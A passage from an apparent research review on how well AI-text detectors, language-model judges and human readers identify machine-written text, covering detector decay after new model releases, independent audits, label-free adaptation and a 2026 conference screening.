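Newer releases than these have already caused similar failures. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting machine text in mathematical papers, tested its detectors on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out while the paper was being written. At a strict FPR of 0.005%, a text detector that had seen neither model caught 27.4% of the proofs written by GPT-6 Astra. After the researchers added 1,150 passages from the two models, about 1.5% of the training data, it caught 64.5%. The test used only 100 proofs, but such a large gain from so few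 examples suggests that much of the initial failure came from a mismatch between the training data and the new models.

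## Commercial detectors on new models and the effect of updating them

Retraining a detector on a small amount of text from a new model can restore much of the detector's accuracy, so vendors retrain them several times a year. Customers need to know how far accuracy falls when a new model comes out and how long the vendor takes to restore it.

OpenAI's own classifier was too weak for decay to matter much, and the company withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for “Low Rate of Accuracy”* quotes OpenAI's results on a "challenge set" of English texts, where the classifier detected 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 essays were machine-written, it would detect 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the 900 written by people. OpenAI's texts may have been harder to classify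 than ordinary essays, but the results were still too poor for customers to rely on.

### Independent audits

Later products do far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output. The test used 1,992 human passages written before 2020, in six genres ranging from restaurant reviews to novels. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The table gives each detector's worst results.

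| Detector | Highest FPR in any genre | Highest share missed, any genre and model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.75% | 2.0% |
| Originality.ai | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 77.8% | 51.0% |

All three commercial products had their highest miss rates on restaurant reviews by Gemini, which are among the shortest texts in the test.

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and genre that gave the largest gap between TPR and FPR on the test passages themselves. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.000 for novels, and a customer could find such values only with a labelled sample of each genre. However, Pangram's errors on medium and long passages also stayed near zero at thresholds fixed in advance, so the tuning doesn't fully explain its results. The newest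 of the four models had been public for about three months when the paper came out, so the vendors may already have trained on its text. Jabarian and Imas expect the results to change and recommend regular audits.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested detectors on newer models in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, published before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine texts, either from a plain prompt of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog, or in imitation of a particular author's style.

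| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted texts missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

All three products missed less than 1% of the texts generated with plain prompts, but 10% to 18% of the imitations. Most of these misses were in scientific writing, where each product missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations, compared with 1% to 5% in fiction. Of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms, however, 16 were in fiction.

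Pangram made no errors in the plain-prompt test. Allowing for sampling error, its true miss rate was probably below 1% and its false positive rate below 0.6%, so the total variation distance between these authors' passages and the models' plainly prompted text was at least about 0.98. The default prose of three leading models was therefore still distinguishable from the writing of professional authors in mid-2026.

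The most recent audit, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), tested a later version of Pangram, 4.1, on 24 pooled public datasets. Pangram caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. It flagged none of 9,687 English documents that the researchers were confident people had written. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram. The machine texts come from existing datasets, so most of the models that wrote them were probably older than the detector. For articles published after all the models' release dates, the researchers had no independent record of who wrote them and used Pangram's verdicts as the reference, so that comparison can't reveal Pangram's mistakes.

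### What vendors report about new models

None of these audits tested a product in the days after a major language model's release, when it is most likely to fail. Vendors do test their products then, and their results are nearly always good. In their 2024 technical report, Emi and Spero wrote that Pangram detected more than 99.6% of the texts from each of seven open models it had not trained on, at a 1% FPR. Several of these models, including Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so their prose may have resembled the ChatGPT text in Pangram's training data.

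GPT-5 was a harder test, since Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors missed most of its rewrites until they had trained on it. On the day GPT-5 was released, Emi (2025) reported in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?* that Pangram, with no training on GPT-5, caught 3,668 of 3,675 GPT-5 texts (99.8%). The company wrote the prompts using its standard techniques. If Pangram's training texts came from similar prompts, this tested the detector on a new model but a familiar task.

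GPTZero also published results from before and after retraining. Napier (2025) reported in *GPTZero’s Massive AI Detector Update for Summer 2025* that the new version caught 95.0% of GPT-5's texts at a 1% FPR before training on any of them. After retraining, the detection rate was 97.6%, according to Napier (2025) in *GPTZero detects GPT-5 even better in our August update*. For GPT-5 mini, the rate rose from 92.2% to 97.1%. These results suggest that the new generation lowered GPTZero's detection rate by only about three to five points, and that the company recovered the loss within the month.

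The two companies' accounts of GPTZero's accuracy conflict. Emi also gave GPTZero ten GPT-5 texts, and it classified all ten as human. If GPTZero caught 95% of texts like these, the chance of it missing all ten would be about one in ten trillion. Emi may have tested the version that GPTZero was about to replace. Napier reports that the new version raised recall on one reasoning model by over 40%, which suggests that the old one was poor at detecting text from OpenAI's recent models. GPTZero's default setting may also be stricter than a 1% FPR, and Emi's prompts asked for unusual pieces such as a crochet pattern.

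### How long a gap lasts

The best-documented failure of a commercial detector is Pangram's on GPT-5.4. Soon after the model's release, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 scientific abstracts and ran the results through Pangram. Pangram labelled only 34% of them as machine-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on similar rewrites by older models. With 100 texts, the true rate could be from about 25% to 44%. Detection improved greatly after Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May.

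That recovery shows that mismatch caused the failure. The failure came with a different release from the failures in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, where detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier versions had little trouble with GPT-5.4. Which releases a detector fails on depends on what it has learned, so one product's failure on a release doesn't necessarily mean another will fail on it.

Pangram released version 3.2 on 27 February 2026 (Thai, 2026, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*), six days before OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) appeared on 5 March. Version 3.3 came out on 13 May, 69 days after GPT-5.4, and the corrected version 3.3.2 followed on 18 May. In the announcement, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been "incorrectly flagged as human". The company dated the problem to "the last few weeks", but Ren and colleagues had seen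 it from the start.

Pangram reported a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than a fourfold one on Claude Opus 4.7. The announcement doesn't make clear whether these figures refer to the share of texts caught or the share missed. If they refer to the share caught, version 3.2 can have caught at most a third of GPT-5.5 Pro's texts and a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7's. If they refer to the share missed, version 3.2 might have missed, for example, 4% of texts and the new version 1%.

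Ten weeks is much longer than Pangram's earlier statements suggest. In a post on GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3, the company described a system that could begin training on a new model "within hours" of its public release. Besides starting a training run, the company must notice the problem and check that the new version doesn't wrongly flag more human writing. Noticing may have been the harder part here, because Pangram's own tests at the time showed a 99.5% detection rate for GPT-5.4, according to Ren and colleagues.

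Pangram updates its detector at irregular intervals. It released version 3.0 on 11 December 2025 (Pangram, 2025), version 3.1 on 16 January 2026 (Emi, Thai and colleagues, *Pangram 3.1*, 2026) and version 4 on 29 July 2026 (Pangram press release, 2026). Including versions 3.2 and 3.3, the intervals between releases were 36, 42, 75 and 77 days. OpenAI released both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between versions 3.2 and 3.3, so a detector can fall behind by more than one model before its next update.

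Customers may use a version of a detector that is older than the vendor's latest. Pangram kept version 3 available until 30 September 2026, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). Nakajima and Mizuno were still testing version 3.3.2 that September, more than a month after version 4 came out. Readers of a detection result therefore need to know which version produced it.

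An average over many models can also hide a high miss rate on some of them. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* reproduces Pangram's own figures for about 520,000 texts from 26 models. Version 4 missed 0.34% of the texts. The previous version missed 1.99% overall but 5.1% of those from Gemini models. These figures cover only models that existed when Pangram compiled them, but customers need to know the miss rate on models released later.

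### Why audits and failures disagree

Published miss rates for Pangram in 2025 and 2026 range from zero to two-thirds. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this range because it varies the task and keeps the generator fixed. The study used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash either wrote a new abstract from the body of the article or lightly refined the existing one. For the articles from 2013 to 2015, Pangram missed 2.6% of the new abstracts and 35.6% of the refined ones. GPTZero missed 15.7% and 62.4%, respectively.

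| Test | Pangram version | Machine text | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emi | August 2025 | GPT-5, company's own prompts | 0.2% |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | New abstracts by Gemini 3 Flash | 2.6% |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | Human abstracts refined by Gemini 3 Flash | 35.6% |
| Ren and colleagues | Probably 3.2 | Abstracts rewritten by GPT-5.4 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | Plain prompts, three models | 0% |
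| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | Imitation of an author, same models | 10% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | Rewritten abstracts, 23 versions | 32% |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | Texts from 24 public datasets | 3% |

Much of the spread in miss rates comes from how much the text drew on human writing. All the tests with miss rates above 30% used rewritten or refined human abstracts, while those with rates under 5% used mostly or entirely text that a model had written from scratch. It's also debatable whether missing a refined abstract is an error, since Karr and colleagues regard light refinement as legitimate help and see flagging it as the problem.

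Genre alone has a smaller effect. Scientific writing was the hardest genre in Epoch AI's imitation test, but Pangram caught every scientific passage from a plain prompt and nearly every new abstract by Gemini 3 Flash. Scientific prose seems to be harder to detect mainly when the prompt also brings the model closer to a human original. Ren and colleagues and Karr and colleagues both found that deliberate evasion can lower detection rates much further.

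Pangram did well on older models under the same conditions, so the genre and rewriting prompt alone can't explain its failure on GPT-5.4. The new model must have mattered, but Pangram's own 99.5% result suggests that it wasn't enough by itself. Ren and colleagues mention text length and their unfamiliar prompt and data as possible reasons for the conflict between the two results. The failure most likely required both a new model and a type of text that the detector had classified correctly only by a small margin. If so, vendors who check new models only with their standard prompts will miss such failures.

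Researchers also disagree about how to treat intermediate verdicts. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) divides that version's score into four bands: human up to 0.25, lightly assisted up to 0.5, moderately assisted up to 0.75, and machine-written above that. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict on a machine text as a miss. Counting it as a detection would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on the imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Desai and colleagues counted assisted text as half machine-written.

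These rules affect comparisons between audits, but they can't explain the large failures. Ren and colleagues counted "assisted" as a detection, as did Nakajima and Mizuno, so both miss rates would have been at least as high under Epoch AI's stricter rule.

### Adapting to incoming text without labels

Retraining a detector usually requires labelled text from the new model. Ren and colleagues propose test-time adaptation, which instead retrains the detector on the texts that users submit, without any record of who wrote them. The method relies on many of these texts coming from the same few models and therefore resembling each other. A thousand texts from an unfamiliar model form a recognisable group, even though any one of them may look like the work of an unusual human writer.

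The detector starts with a collection of known human writing, $H$, and an unlabelled mixture of incoming texts, $U$. In its ideal form, it looks for the classifier $f$ that solves

$$\min_f\ P_U\big(f(X)=\text{human}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_H\big(f(X)=\text{human}\big)=1$$

The classifier must accept all the known human writing and, within that limit, classify as little of the incoming text as human as possible. If the people who wrote the incoming texts write like those in the known collection, the classifier must accept their texts too. It can then reject only machine text, which it learns to detect without labelled examples of machine text.

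In practice, Ren and colleagues use an existing algorithm that works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish the known human sentences from the incoming batch as a whole.
2. Estimate the human share of the batch by comparing high scores. Suppose 30% of known human sentences score above some high value, but only 15% of the batch does. If almost no machine sentence scores that high, about half the batch must be human.
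3. Set aside that share of the batch, choosing the sentences that look most human. Treat the rest as machine text and train the classifier again.
4. Keep alternating between the estimate and the training.

A variant also uses labelled machine text from older models. Both versions fine-tune DistilBERT, a small relative of RoBERTa, and training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on abstracts rewritten by five models from four developers. Its detection rates were close to or above those of an ordinary classifier trained on labelled text from the same model. A classifier trained only on a different model's text did much worse. These results suggest that a vendor with enough incoming text could close a gap like the one for GPT-5.4 without waiting to identify and label the new model's output.

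The test conditions were favourable. Half the incoming sentences were machine-written. All the human abstracts, known and incoming, dated from 2020, so the constraint covered the incoming human writing by design. If a vendor's known human texts are older than the incoming ones or come from other genres, the algorithm may classify unfamiliar human writing as machine-written, and the vendor has no labels to reveal the error.

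The method also needs a batch of texts, so a teacher with one essay can't use it. It will work less well if the machine texts come from many models with little in common. Its estimate of the human share becomes inaccurate if machine sentences reach the highest scores, and no version of it can work if machine text becomes indistinguishable from human text. The researchers set the threshold at 0.5, where the adapted detector still misclassified about one human sentence in ten in a related experiment, so their results don't show how it would perform at a 1% FPR. The method also raises a fairness problem, because the verdict on one author's text depends partly on what other people submitted at the same time.

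### Drift in human writing

A frozen detector can also lose accuracy because human prose changes, even if no new model appears. Ren and colleagues could measure this effect on its own because people wrote nearly all the abstracts published before late 2022. They trained detectors with human abstracts from 2010 and tested them on human abstracts from each year up to 2020.

A widely used method that estimates the share of machine text from word frequencies gave 2.3% for the 2010 sentences and 15.1% for the 2020 sentences, although the true share in 2020 was close to zero. The researchers' DistilBERT classifier wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% from 2020. Part of this increase may come from subject matter, since computer science made up a much larger share of arXiv by 2020. Whether the cause was topic or style, anyone who used such a detector would have made the same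 false accusations.

This kind of decay is harder to repair. A vendor can generate as much labelled text from a new model as it can pay for, but to cover new human writing it needs recent texts that certainly came from people. Since 2022, vendors have not been able to be sure that a person wrote an ordinary web page or journal article. Ren and colleagues know of no solution except paying people to write under supervision, and they note that paid writing would differ from other human writing.

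They also tried a reversed version of their method, which starts from known machine text and learns what current human writing looks like from the incoming mixed batch. This version passed 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% from 2020. But it was worse at catching machine text, and it assumes that the machine text in the batch resembles the machine text already collected. Each version therefore handles change in one kind of text by assuming that the other stays stable, while in real submissions both change at once.

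Drift can also distort estimates of how many people use AI. When Ren and colleagues trained detectors on 2020 data and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025, the ordinary classifiers' estimates of the increase in machine text were more than three times as large as the adaptive method's. Pangram 3.3.2's estimates were close to the adaptive method's. A large, regularly updated training set may have protected it from drift so far.

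Karr and colleagues' results are more ambiguous. Pangram 3.2 flagged none of their 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. The rate for recent abstracts was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Theologians may use AI more, or recent writing in theology may have features that cause false positives. Karr and colleagues had no record of how the abstracts were written, so they could not distinguish these explanations. The same difficulty affects the near-zero false positive rates in every audit, because researchers measure them mostly on older texts, whose human authorship is easier to establish.

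### The 2026 NeurIPS screening

In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view, required submissions to be written by people and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The track's chairs report that they used the detector Pangram 3.3.2 to enforce this rule (NeurIPS, 2026). They rejected 178 of 969 submissions without review. For another 123, they told the authors to provide evidence of how they had written their papers.

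Pangram divides a paper into windows of text, classifies each one and reports the percentage it classifies as machine-written. With the default windows of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the papers scored at least 90%. The chairs worried that Pangram might flag a whole window because of a small amount of machine text, so they repeated the analysis on the same papers with windows of about 100 words, and only 12.7% scored at least 90%.

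The chairs used the shorter windows and combined the scores with other evidence. They rejected 77 papers for scoring at least 90%. They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% and had an author with other suspicious or rejected submissions. The remaining 22 rejected papers scored at least 50%, although their authors had declared no use of AI or left the declaration out. Only 123 authors, all with papers that scored between 80% and 90%, could appeal. They had to supply a version history showing the paper before and after the use of AI.

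Some of the chairs' checks were reassuring: Pangram gave a score of 50% or more to none of 159 papers from a related 2022 conference, and to only 1% of 204 papers from the same conference in 2025. The 2025 result makes a large rise in false positives from recent human writing less likely. Still, finding no errors in 159 papers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.9%, or 18 papers in a track of this size. Random errors in single windows would rarely add up to a score of 90%. The greater risk is to authors whose writing resembles machine text throughout, because of their style or their permitted use of AI.

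The chairs tested permitted uses on a small sample. They had GPT-5.5 edit 100-word passages from ten older papers in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of the clearly permitted edits. Karr and colleagues, by contrast, found that Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of older abstracts after light refinement. If the true rate were 64% in both tests, the chance of no flags in ten passages would be about 1 in 30,000, so either the edits must have differed or the newer version of Pangram must treat them differently. Authors who asked a model to improve a paragraph could have received edits resembling either kind, and ten passages can't show how often they received each.

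The date of the screening also affected who was caught. The chairs used a version that Pangram had just updated for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The previous version, in use before 13 May, would probably have missed many papers written with those models while still catching papers written with older ones. Until a detector is updated, two authors who break the same rule can get different decisions because one used a newer model.

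## Human readers and language models as judges of machine text

People can judge whether a machine wrote a text without a purpose-built detector, either by reading it closely or by giving it to a general-purpose language model. If a human reader or language model recognises machine text that an older detector misses, that result can help to distinguish mismatch from convergence, just as a second detector's result can.

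### Language models from three periods

In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models both write texts and judge them. Two date from 2023 and early 2024, five from 2024–25 and eight from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote 1,000 texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words, from prompts matched to 1,000 human texts in M4GT-Bench, a public benchmark. A fixed instruction required plain prose without headings or lists, which removed formatting as an easy clue. Every model then labelled all 16,000 texts "human" or "machine" and explained each verdict. Of the 240,000 verdicts, 233,428 were valid.

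| Judges | Accuracy, 2023–early 2024 text | Accuracy, 2024–25 text | Accuracy, 2026 text | 2026 machine texts missed | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 (2 models) | 51.5% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 (5 models) | 61.8% | 61.9% | 57.7% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 (8 models) | 94.6% | 95.1% | 91.5% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

Average accuracy rose from 52.0% for the oldest group of judges to 60.5% for the middle group and 93.7% for the newest. The oldest models labelled most texts "human", including most machine texts. The middle group correctly identified more machine texts but also mislabelled more than a third of the human ones.

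Yuan and colleagues also report F1, a score that combines the machine texts caught ($TP$), the machine texts missed ($FN$) and the human texts wrongly flagged ($FP$):

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The oldest judges had an average F1 of only 22.8%, less than half their accuracy. F1 is lower because it leaves out human texts correctly labelled as human, which were nearly all that these judges got right. Suppose a judge catches 160 of 1,000 machine texts and wrongly flags 130 of 1,000 human ones. It is right about 1,030 of the 2,000 texts, an accuracy of 51.5%, but its F1 is 320/1,290, or 24.8%. F1 can also be misleadingly high when a judge labels too many texts "machine". Labelling every text that way gives an F1 of 67% with an accuracy of only 50%. The 70% F1 of Llama 3.3, one of the middle group, is therefore less impressive than it looks, and its accuracy was 64%.

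Accuracy was about four points lower on text from 2026 than on text from 2024–25 for both the middle and newest groups of judges. The oldest judges were close to guessing on all the text, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. The four-point drop understates the change for the newest group, whose share of missed machine texts more than doubled, from 6.1% to 13.4%.

Most of that loss came from three of the eight newest judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Their average accuracy fell from about 89% on 2024–25 text to 81% on 2026 text. The other five fell only about one point, from 98.8% to 97.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored between 98.4% and 99.0% on every writer from GPT-3.5 onwards. The newer writers' text seems to lack some of the features that weaker judges depend on, but it still has enough for the stronger judges to detect it.

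Desai and colleagues found the same improvement in judges with a finer timeline of 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Accuracy at identifying who wrote a text's words rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. These averages include human drafts that a model had reworded, sometimes very lightly. At a 1% FPR on English texts, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 96.1% of the texts with machine-written prose and GPT-6.1 Sol caught 95.3%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive open model, caught 62.0%. A user who asks an AI to check a text may therefore get a very good judge or a poor one, depending on the model.

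### Models judging their own text

None of the 15 judges in the larger study was most accurate on its own text. The study therefore does not confirm a 2025 report by Ji and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Yuan's, that six models were especially good at recognising their own writing.

For a fairer comparison, Yuan and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy on its own text against its average accuracy on text by other models from the same period. From the oldest of the three groups to the newest, the averages were 51.1% on their own text and 51.9% on the other models' text, 60.6% and 62.3%, and 91.3% and 91.5%. The difference was statistically significant for seven judges. Four of them (Llama 3.3, Claude Opus 4.7, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Qwen3.6) did better on their own text, by 0.9 to 5.9 points, and three (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1) did worse, by 5.1 to 8.2 points.

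Even these differences may have little to do with self-recognition, because the comparison keeps the judge fixed and changes the text, and some models' text is harder to detect whichever model is judging. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed about 11% of its own texts and almost none of those by older models. Three other judges, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, also had their lowest accuracy on Gemini's text. Of the 2026 texts, MiMo's were the easiest for both MiMo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

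Earlier results on self-recognition are just as mixed. According to Yuan and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could identify their own text at a rate above chance. Bai and colleagues tested ten models in 2025 and found that the models rarely recognized their own text. They tended to attribute good writing to GPT or Claude, regardless of its source.

Recent models can often identify which company's model wrote a text, even when that company is not their own developer. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It was just as accurate on two models released after it, so some of a company's style must carry over from one release to the next. But it named the right company for only 20% of texts from eight other developers' models. It never named the exact model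 for texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company instead.

### The reasons that the models give

Yuan and colleagues examined in detail 840 explanations that six judges gave for 140 texts. They searched for words linked to particular cues and compared the explanations for machine texts that a judge caught with those for texts it missed. References to structure, such as a tidy introduction and conclusion, were more common when the judge caught the text. They appeared in 91.4% of GPT-4o's explanations for machine texts it caught and 33.3% of those for texts it missed. References to specific details were more common in the misses. They appeared in 40.0% of Mixtral's explanations for texts it caught and 65.6% of those for texts it missed, which suggests that concrete examples can make machine text pass for human.

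Judges took other cues as signs of either human or machine authorship. Mixtral's explanations mentioned coherence about equally often in both cases (83.3% and 85.6%). Two judges gave opposite verdicts on one GPT-3.5 text about medical malpractice. DeepSeek-V3's explanation cited the text's detail and coherence as signs of a human author, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cited predictable transitions and a uniform tone as signs of a machine.

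Word searches count a feature as mentioned whether the explanation describes it as present in the text or missing from it. For example, one of GPT-5.5's explanations, that a text has no "specific contextual details", would count as a mention of specificity. An explanation may also have been written to fit the verdict rather than to describe how the model reached it. The explanations are therefore weak evidence about which differences the judges use.

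### Untrained readers

Most people are poor judges of machine text. *Team Unibuc* (Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu, 2025) reports that readers were about 70% accurate on GPT-2's text in a 2020 study by Ippolito and colleagues, and no better than chance on GPT-3's in a 2021 study by Clark and colleagues. The newer model may not explain the whole drop, because the two studies used different readers.

Readers' accuracy was close to chance in later studies as well. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants, who were 50–52% accurate on personal profiles and similar self-presentations. Training raised readers' accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55%. Professional experience with student writing helps a little at best. In a 2025 study by Fiedler and Döpke, described in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written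 academic texts and 64% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were machine-written, lecturers at those rates would catch 57 of them and wrongly suspect 324 of the 900 written by students.

The most recent large test of human readers used older generators. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked readers to rate news passages on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings hardly differed between human and machine passages, or among the six generators, which ranged from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o. However, about 98% of the passages were machine-written, which leaves few human ones for comparison. The reported counts also conflict. If 1,054 participants had each rated at least five passages, they would have made at least 5,270 judgements, but the paper reports 2,318. The study therefore adds little to the earlier evidence, and there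 appears to be no comparable reader study of the leading models of 2026.

### Experienced readers

People who often use chatbots for writing do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words. Each human article had a machine counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The readers received no training and never learned which answers were right.

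Two groups of readers judged the first 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four readers who never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. The five who regularly used them for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. Both groups were confident in their judgments, averaging 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. A study with only the first group would have wrongly suggested that readers can't tell GPT-4o's articles from those of journalists.

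Russell and colleagues found that one early participant, who edited machine text every day, did almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well, so the group was not simply the best scorers picked out afterwards. The five judged 300 articles in total, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. It labelled none of the 150 human-written articles as machine text, although with a sample of that size the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 2%.

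In their explanations, the more experienced readers most often mentioned vocabulary, such as an overuse of "crucial" and "testament", followed by sentence structure, grammar and originality. They also noticed when every quoted expert sounded like the article itself. The less experienced readers tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone, and many expected machines to make more grammatical mistakes than people, though machines make fewer.

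*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human* (2025) points to a similar divide between readers in literary taste. In the study, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred human excerpts to those from prompted models by a factor of six to eight. The 516 general readers favoured the machine excerpts for writing quality, and agreed with each other much less than the trained readers did. The study measured preference, not detection, but it also suggests that trained readers respond to differences that most people overlook.

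### Whether experience carries over to new models

OpenAI released o1-pro, a reasoning model, during Russell and colleagues' study, so they could test their five experienced readers on a kind of model none of the readers had used. Four readers still caught at least 90% of its articles. The fifth, who had caught 87% to 100% in earlier rounds, caught only 5 of 30. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. The group's average detection rate fell from 92.7% on GPT-4o to 79.3% on o1-pro, but the majority vote still caught 29 of the 30 articles.

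An earlier switch to another vendor's model caused a milder failure. One reader's detection rate fell to 80% on articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same reader wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles. This reader relied heavily on a mental list of overused words and was unfamiliar with those common in Claude's writing. Three other readers who had never used Claude caught nearly all of its articles.

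These failures resemble mismatch in a trained detector. A group whose members rely on different cues is less vulnerable, but the evidence covers only five people and one new kind of model. Such readers also keep using new models at work, so they are more like a regularly retrained detector than a frozen one. It is unknown how well they would do after two years away from chatbots.

### Mismatch or memory

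Binoculars, a frozen detector, caught 29 of 30 articles by GPT-4o at its strict setting but only 3 of 30 by o1-pro. The majority vote of experienced readers caught 29 of the 30 o1-pro articles and flagged none of the 30 human articles. Even after allowing for sampling error, the readers' result implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.7 between the o1-pro and human articles. Binoculars therefore failed on text that was still clearly different from human writing, which points to a mismatch between the detector and the new model rather than convergence of machine text with human writing.

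The success of the 2026 language models as judges seems to support the same conclusion for newer text. For each of the eight 2026 writers in the study by Yuan and colleagues, the best judge was at least 98.6% accurate. On fresh human texts, that accuracy would imply a total variation distance of at least 0.97. But M4GT-Bench has been public since 2024, and the newest judges may have trained on its human texts. A judge that recognised those texts could label everything unfamiliar "machine" and score almost perfectly without detecting any difference in the writing. Yuan and colleagues do not test for this. Exposure alone can't be enough, since some of the 2024–25 models may also have trained on the benchmark and that group still flagged over a third of the human texts. But larger and newer models may have memorised more.

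Desai and colleagues tested whether memory could explain their results. On 200 stories written by people or models after the judges' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in the test, the leading judges agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98%, although Pangram's verdicts may be wrong. A text from before 2022 is almost certainly human, so the researchers also checked whether the judges were relying on dates by changing every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026. For three leading judges, this changed at most four of the 190 verdicts, no more than running the same prompt twice did. Memory is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the late-2026 judges were accurate, but these checks don't cover the models or the human texts in Yuan and colleagues' study.

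A better explanation for the improvement is that newer models were trained on far more machine text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of web pages from August 2026 was machine-written. Training on such pages gives a model many examples of recent models' writing, but none from models released after its training ended.

A language model used as a judge can go out of date like any other detector. When Russell and colleagues used a late-2024 version of GPT-4o as a judge, it caught all 30 of the articles by GPT-4o but only 17 of the 30 by o1-pro. They then added a guidebook to the prompt, compiled from the experienced readers' lists of clues, and GPT-4o caught 24 of the o1-pro articles. Its false alarms also rose, from one human article in 30 to two. The guidebook did not retrain the model, so the articles must already have contained many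 of the clues GPT-4o had missed.

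## Whether the features of machine text shrink as models improve

When Nakajima and Mizuno trained and tested a detector on the same model version, the median TPR across their 23 versions was 99.9% at a 1% FPR. Total variation distance (TV) is at least the TPR minus the FPR, so for a typical version, the TV between its rewrites and the human abstracts was at least 0.989.

This minimum barely changed from June 2023 to August 2026. Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23 versions, had the lowest TPR, 97.4%, which gives a minimum of 0.964. The TPR of GPT-4, the oldest, was between 97.4% and 100%, so the minimum fell by at most 0.026. Even a drop that small might reflect a weaker detector rather than more humanlike text.

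The figures apply only to abstracts from one journal and to one rewriting prompt, because TV compares two particular distributions and a different prompt changes the distribution of machine text. With about 400 training papers, the median minimum was 0.96 for the two-step prompt but 0.75 for a prompt that asked only for better clarity and coherence. For one version it was 0.36. The prompt therefore made far more difference than the model's release date.

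Other genres give similarly high values when the model writes most of the text. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) collected English and Russian texts by 38 models, in genres from news to poetry. A detector they trained on the English texts caught 97.9% of the machine-written ones at a 1% FPR, which implies a TV of at least 0.97 for the mixture as a whole.

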